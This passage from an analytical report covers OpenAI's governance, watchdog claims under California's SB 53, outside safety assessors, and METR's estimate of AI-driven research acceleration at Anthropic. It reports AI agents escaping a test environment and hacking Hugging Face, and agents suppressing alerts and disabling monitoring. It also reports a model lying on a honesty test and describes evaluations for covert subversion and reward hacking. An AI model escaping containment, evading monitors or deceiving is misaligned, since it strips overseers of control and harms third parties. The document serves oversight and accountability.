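OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge and did not respond to Nolan. The Files therefore contain OpenAI's published statements, mostly as evidence against the company, but no reply to the accusations. The site's front page dates the last update to the day of publication and lists no corrections.

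At least one finding is in dispute. The Files' phrase for Altman's departure from Y Combinator, "forced out", goes further than the account of Paul Graham, one of its founders. Graham has said that Y Combinator did not fire Altman but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI. He also objected to how The New Yorker described the departure in its long investigation of Altman, published in April 2026. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, thought Graham was rejecting something the article had not said.

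The compilers also included only concerns about OpenAI. Johnston told The Verge that they were "just putting that information in front of the reader", who could draw their own conclusions. The Files' front page is less neutral, calling the restructuring "the final unmasking of a company that can no longer sustain its founding myth". Haworth said in the press release that Altman had "repeatedly lied". The compilers are entitled to argue a case, but readers should treat the Files as evidence selected to support the case against OpenAI.

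No comparable archive exists for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so the Files can't show whether OpenAI is unusual. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both rank OpenAI second among the companies they rate, which is probably much higher than someone who had read only the Files would guess. The rankings are compatible with the Files, because a company can publish a fairly good framework while its chief executive misleads the board.

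The witnesses had interests as well. Leike left for Anthropic, a competitor run by Dario Amodei, who described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting", according to a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, have founded AI companies. The witnesses were well placed to know what happened, and their interests don't make their accounts false, but readers have to weigh them. The archive's statement of independence doesn't address the witnesses' interests, since it covers only the compilers.

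According to that statement, which does not name the groups' donors, neither group took money or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. This addresses a doubt the journalist Filonov raised in *The OpenAI Files* about who was behind the archive at a time when OpenAI's relations with Microsoft were strained.

### After the recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its restructuring, which it called a recapitalisation, on October 28, 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their profits, which was the main prediction in the Files. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the new company's directors.

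The Files' account of who controls OpenAI is now partly out of date. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI uses its charitable assets for their intended purpose and puts safety first. Directors deciding questions of safety and security may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. This requirement is stronger than anything in the plan that the Files describe. But the Foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members at first, so if the Foundation had used its power to replace the company's directors, it would mostly have been replacing its own.

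People still disagree about how much the Foundation's control means. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued the reverse of the archive's complaint, that the charity's control of the board and its legally enforceable mission endanger ordinary investors, who will bear the cost if profit and mission conflict. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, published a critical update in September. According to the update, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and realised it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

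Court evidence has been the main test of the other findings. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued over the company's change of purpose, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reproduces private messages from October 2022 in which Sutskever told Altman he felt "betrayed" by a fellow board member who had founded a direct competitor. OpenAI's leaders were therefore discussing a director's conflict of interest more than two years before the subject appeared in the Files.

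The trial also improved on the Files' best guess at Altman's investments. The newsletter Analytics Drift reported that a court filing gave figures for them, including his stakes in Helion, Reddit and Retro Biosciences, which the Files had also listed. Altman has said he withdrew from the final approval of OpenAI's deals with companies in which he had a stake. In May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him that it was investigating possible conflicts of interest.

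Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, according to another article in Fortune (2024). Sworn testimony in a deposition quoted by Rude Vulture explains that the directors found out through gossip, although they had every formal right to know. Guests at a gathering asked one of them, Adam D'Angelo, about possible conflicts of interest in the fund, and he then put the question to his colleagues. Some information about the fund was also available to outsiders. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an independent analysis, relied on filings that anyone can search on the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

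It is hard to show that the Files changed anything at OpenAI. The attorney general said his investigation had lasted a year and a half by October 2025, so it began more than a year before the archive appeared. A month before the Files were published, OpenAI had also dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. The Midas Project and its allies later gathered more than 10,000 signatures, including those of Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, for an open letter asking seven questions about the restructuring. The archive may have helped them recruit signatories, but OpenAI made its concessions to a state official who could demand documents and threaten to block the deal.

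## Checking companies against California's AI safety law

California's SB 53 requires each large AI developer to write and publish its own safety framework, follow it, and avoid misleading the public about whether it is complying. The framework must explain how the company will prevent catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

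Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project co-published the OpenAI Files, considers this a very low bar. He says a company has to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about the plan and follow it until the company changes it.

SB 53's design suits outside watchdogs. An outsider can allege a breach by comparing a company's framework with the system card for its latest model and finding a promised step that the card doesn't report. No one has to take measurements, as they would to prove that a factory had broken a pollution limit. The company wrote both documents, so it can argue about how to interpret them but can hardly deny what is in them. This method misses a company that reports every step but carries some out badly. A watchdog also can't impose the penalty itself, so it has to persuade the attorney general to act.

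### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. According to Fortune (2026), Altman announced that it was the company's first model to reach a "high" rating for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model gets that rating if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

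A table in the framework lists what OpenAI must do at each rating. For a high rating in cybersecurity, the requirements include "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from escaping human control while OpenAI's own staff are using it.

The Midas Project read the entry literally and concluded that OpenAI had broken its framework and the law, because GPT-5.3-Codex had the high rating and OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

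OpenAI had already given its answer in a note in the model's system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combines high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI did not believe that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

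The table gives OpenAI some support. In the column describing the risks the safeguards address, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its sandboxes or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its control of all other risks. If the safeguards are meant for that risk, a model without that autonomy arguably doesn't need them.

But the condition is missing from the column that sets out what OpenAI should do. A separate table in the framework deals with long-range autonomy directly. It lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response when an autonomous model is rated high in any category. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that rule, which favors reading the entry literally.

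Stein-Perlman reviewed the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, ten months before the dispute, when nobody yet had a stake in how the clause was read. He leaned towards the Midas Project's interpretation, concluding that a high cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. But he called the framework unclear about autonomy, which he thought might turn out to be the crucial trigger. Others thought the clause was unambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said so publicly, and Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case.

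As Stein-Perlman noted, OpenAI's framework accepts a lack of autonomy as one possible argument that a model is safe. In practice, the two readings differ mainly over whether OpenAI had to make and support that argument in a safeguards report. The Midas Project's reading requires this, while OpenAI's reading lets the company skip the report once it has decided that the model lacks autonomy.

The evidence for that decision was thin. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the result. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. Such monitoring could not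 prevent harm as a safeguards report would require.

On the text alone, the Midas Project has the better case. OpenAI's strongest point is that it disclosed its interpretation when it released the model, so it did not hide the problem. But a law that makes companies follow their published rules would mean little if they could rely on unpublished intentions. The clause leaves OpenAI another possible defence because nobody has defined "large-scale" internal deployment, but the company's reported reply did not use it.

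Few clauses in these frameworks are firm enough to support such an argument. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the same framework demands, encourages or merely allows.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI. It would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

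### Three releases without risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for most of these risks.

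The Midas Project then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's system cards and found none for GPT-5.6 preview (released in June), GPT-5.6 (July), or GPT-6 Astra (September). It alleged three violations, as Forlini (2026) reported on September 14 in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

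OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its existing practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework does not cover loss of control.

The two documents overlap a good deal:

| Risk | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Closest match in the Preparedness Framework |
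|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three | Tiers 2 and 3 nearly repeat the definitions of "high" and "critical" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Three | The same holds for biological and chemical weapons; OpenAI only researches nuclear and radiological risks |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined yet | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement covers part of it |

OpenAI promised less than the commitment Forlini describes, which is to give every new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not yet defined any tiers for manipulation. It also wrote that when a model launches, it publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not expressly promise to publish the model's tier.

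The missing tier matters little for hacking, because OpenAI rated Astra "critical", and it is clear from the definitions that this amounts to tier 3. Ratings for biological and chemical weapons can be converted to tiers in the same way.

The claim about loss of control is fairly good, and stronger than the weak claim about missing tiers, but it depends on what else OpenAI published. OpenAI wrote without qualification that it currently estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be, and it promised to publish details of its assessments. If it published nothing on the subject for three models in a row, it did not do what it said. OpenAI could reply that its tests for AI self-improvement are those details, since its governance framework treats self-improvement as one source of the danger. A judge would then have to decide how little information still counts as "details".

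The February allegation is based on a firmer clause than the September one, but that clause comes from a document that OpenAI now describes as going beyond legal requirements in places. The September allegation is based on looser wording, but in a document that OpenAI has designated as its framework under SB 53.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic had split its promises in the same way before the law took effect. It already had a detailed safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. According to Gallagher, the second document is much thinner and defines risk levels without tying any binding safeguards to them. She expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The detailed promises are therefore in the document that is not legally binding. A watchdog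 can still catch a company breaking such promises, but the attorney general may have no case under SB 53.

Gallagher also criticises the size of the penalty. She puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation would be about 0.00014% of it. She proposes that an independent expert body write the standards, as happens in American accounting. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, sees the law's flexibility as a possible strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Gallagher agrees with Ball that legislators should not write the technical rules, but she doesn't want the companies to write them either.

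Companies accused of breaking their own rules have usually answered that the rule did not apply. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 although the model had lied in 71.9% of cases on the MASK test, above xAI's limit of 50%. xAI justified this by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Google gave a similar answer in February 2026. It had promised new safety evaluations for any update that brought "a material increase in performance". It then updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing ones applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1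 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but only Google knew which model its customers were using.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later court filing. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

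Critics returned to the Preparedness Framework in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Johnston and Calvin both said the models seemed to have reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity, which should have triggered OpenAI's promise to halt development. Comparing texts could not settle the matter this time, because the answer depended on what the unreleased models could do, and OpenAI had the evidence.

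The incident also makes the February dispute look less like a technicality. The disputed clause was about keeping a skilled hacking model under control inside the company, and OpenAI lost control of such models there five months later. That does not prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was a different model in a different setting. No one has shown that the missing safeguards would have stopped the attack, either.

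The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. The Frontier Governance Framework has a similar gap, because OpenAI applies it to released models but to internal models only in some cases.

In August OpenAI asked California to close the gap by extending the law to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The company had fought SB 53's predecessor, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's new account of that history "a little funny" but welcomed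 the proposal, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release. The legislative session was almost over by then, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

### Investigation and lawsuit

In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on September 30 he served a subpoena on OpenAI. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California's laws. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

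The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI has two legal grounds. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight when it had neither. The other is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

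SB 53 is not one of the grounds for the state's case, and the opening summary mentions neither that law nor the Midas Project. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be used. But the summary focuses on deception and unsafe testing. SB 53 was most likely left out because it did not cover the attack.

The state's reasoning is nevertheless similar to the watchdog's. It compares OpenAI's promises with its actions and alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But the state is relying on what happened inside OpenAI, while the Midas Project had only the system cards.

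The lawsuit could also cost OpenAI more than SB 53 would. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so 400 violations by one of them would equal one maximum fine under SB 53. His other demands include court orders to end the practices and the surrender of any profits from them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

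OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and had worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

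### What the subpoena produced

The most important new fact in the complaint is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, about a third. Nobody could have worked out the full number from system cards. So many incidents suggest that OpenAI's test environments failed regularly, whereas the company could have described a single escape as an accident.

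Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, much of what the state received was already available to any watchdog. A subpoena gives the state a right to documents, but a company with good lawyers can delay handing them over for a long time.

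The state also used public documents that an outsider could have cited in a complaint. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later OpenAI study that found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Reading public texts is also faster than state enforcement. The Midas Project made its first allegation within about a week of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The state sued almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack, and it began acting only after the harm had occurred.

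### A report card on OpenAI's agreement

Bonta has a second set of promises to enforce, which OpenAI made in an October 2025 agreement with his office to get its restructuring approved. A year later, critics of the restructuring compared OpenAI's conduct with the agreement's terms in the *OpenAI Report Card*. The report card mentions a letter its writers sent Bonta in May 2026. An Economic Security Project press release describes a letter sent to him that month by EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that includes the project's Californian branch, so the coalition very probably wrote the report card. The coalition wants Bonta to reopen the agreement, which gives it a reason to grade OpenAI severely.

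One easily checked term gave OpenAI a year to appoint another director to the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, several weeks before the deadline. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now serve only the non-profit. According to the report card, OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not its intent. Anyone can confirm from OpenAI's announcements that it met the requirement, but the judgment about intent depends on how one interprets the agreement's purpose.

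The section on safety is less careful. It says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission statement as part of the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams "since then". But OpenAI broke up one of the four, Superalignment, in May 2024, well over a year before the agreement. Elsewhere, the section correctly spreads the closures over about two years. OpenAI closed the last of the four, the Preparedness team, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, and that closure is more relevant to whether OpenAI has kept to the agreement.

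The agreement also requires the Foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The report card can only say that OpenAI's record "suggests it might not" have done so. It cites the Not For Private Gain coalition, which questioned in November 2025 whether a handful of part-time directors could realistically do the work. Outsiders can count the directors but don't know how many people work for the committee or what it has asked to see, both of which Bonta could ask about.

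Some of the report card's best evidence comes from a different legal source, the documents that Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI to hand over. The report card uses them to examine OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders have a stake. About two months after signing the agreement, OpenAI made a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares.

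## Outside assessors given access inside the companies

An embedded assessor belongs to an outside organisation but works with a company's internal systems and staff, under agreed terms, to check what the company says about safety. Companies choose to grant this access, whereas a subpoena or lawsuit can force them to hand over records. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised such access in September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

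Outsiders had tested the companies' models before, but often only the final version, shortly before its release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of its frontier models that confirm its safety claims or add evidence for them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late, because a model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as how staff respond to alarming behaviour, and testing a finished model doesn't reveal those. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded assessor when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging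 Face attack supports its case, because the agents involved were still in testing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of what three of them will do. The fourth, Transluce, describes its own task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

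| Assessor | Subject | Material it may examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during that run, with samples of its behaviour and monitoring records |
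| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts |

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the results they want. A model hacks its reward when it gets the reward without doing the task as the developers intended.

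Apollo has the largest announced team, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Almost all the evidence for the third claim is inside the company. METR may set its own priorities within the one training run it examines. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems again.

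Goodfire's work is less of a public check because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a former takeover target is in an odd position to audit its would-be buyer.

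### The rules for interviews and publication

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has described its terms in the most detail. Its staff will have six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December. Each person needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

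Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction because outsiders know least about internal models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so a worrying result about an internal model could reach a few directors but not the public.

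The same committee helps settle disputes. If Transluce objects to a redaction or a refusal of access, it goes first to its contact at OpenAI and can then appeal to the company's executives and the committee. It can also raise a concern with the committee directly. This gives an assessor a way around a manager who wants to suppress a finding. But nobody has the final say outside OpenAI and its controlling non-profit, whose boards still share most of their members.

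Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If Apollo cannot find a record of the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. It also means insider testimony, which supplied about half of the findings in the OpenAI Files, cannot by itself support a published finding. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

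OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assessed. Labs often want to hire the people best qualified to assess them, and an assessor who hopes for a job at the lab has a reason to be lenient.

Assessors may also have to delay publishing their findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before the findings come out. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about how managers make decisions, which an attacker could not use.

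### Altman's promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had promised to embed independent evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Two months later, many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

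Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where employees discuss their work.

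OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it has a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

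OpenAI has a reasonable case for starting small, and the assessors may not need Slack to find out whether a particular training run produced deceptive behaviour. But the critics are right that Altman promised more. He compared the assessors' access to an employee's, and Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that. A lack of industry standards doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI knows what its employees can see.

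Mowshowitz welcomed the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, and thought the company had chosen credible partners. But he noted that OpenAI presented the programme as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

The lack of Slack access matters most for the kind of evidence insider critics have supplied. OpenAI employees used ordinary internal emails to warn executives about poor monitoring of models in testing. An assessor who sees test results and training records but no messages could miss such a warning unless an approved employee mentioned it.

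### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic went further, at least in what it announced. On October 15, 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to see that information and share their conclusions with the public.

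METR had begun its largest project at Anthropic two months earlier. From August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If each generation of AI helps build a better one, progress could become too fast for companies or governments to control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

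*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. METR worked from Anthropic's records and what Anthropic's staff said. Even so, the access exceeded METR's expectations.

METR published its conclusions on November 5. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and checkable results, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's estimates were:

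| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 23 months. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

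METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". AP (2026) said the report showed that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's finding is narrower, since it concerns well-specified tasks and may not apply to messier work.

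### Findings that needed inside access

An outsider could have estimated part of this by plotting released models' published benchmark scores against their launch dates to see how fast the models improved. But launch dates can mislead, because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Anthropic gave METR the dates on which models became available to most of its employees, so METR could include unreleased models in the timeline.

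Public documents also could not have explained the acceleration. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power Anthropic used for training, though that would have been the simplest explanation. METR could rule this out only because it had seen the company's figures, which Anthropic treats as commercially sensitive. The estimate of AI's share also relied on internal data and interviews.

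METR's most useful finding for an outside watchdog came from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

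Anthropic's public statement was not false, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5, and nobody could have corrected that impression from public documents. SaferAI or the AI Safety Index might even have given Anthropic credit for publishing the risk report.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it in its safety framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compared METR's results with the latest version of the framework. Under that version, Anthropic reaches the "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" threshold when overall progress is twice as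 fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded that it seemed to have done so already.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report. She compared a promise with published evidence, as an outside watchdog would, and could do so only because METR had made some of the evidence public. Her conclusion is less certain than the two texts may make it look, because METR's range includes values well below two, its baseline is not exactly the one in Anthropic's framework, and benchmark scores reflect only part of overall progress.

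### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and could help competitors move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk.

A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, these include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

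The redactions make some of METR's conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can check its arithmetic on published benchmark scores, at least roughly, but they can check much less of its view of the future. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of the report's most important findings, but the public can't see the details behind it. Commentators quickly built on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, possibly less than a year away.

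Earlier in the year, METR had been able to publish more of its important evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the danger that AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. By November it had studied one company in more depth but could publish less of its best evidence. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a study of how a company speeds up its research is bound to contain methods that competitors could copy. But a company could also use that explanation to hide something embarrassing, and readers would have to trust METR to notice and object.

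### Three dismissals at OpenAI

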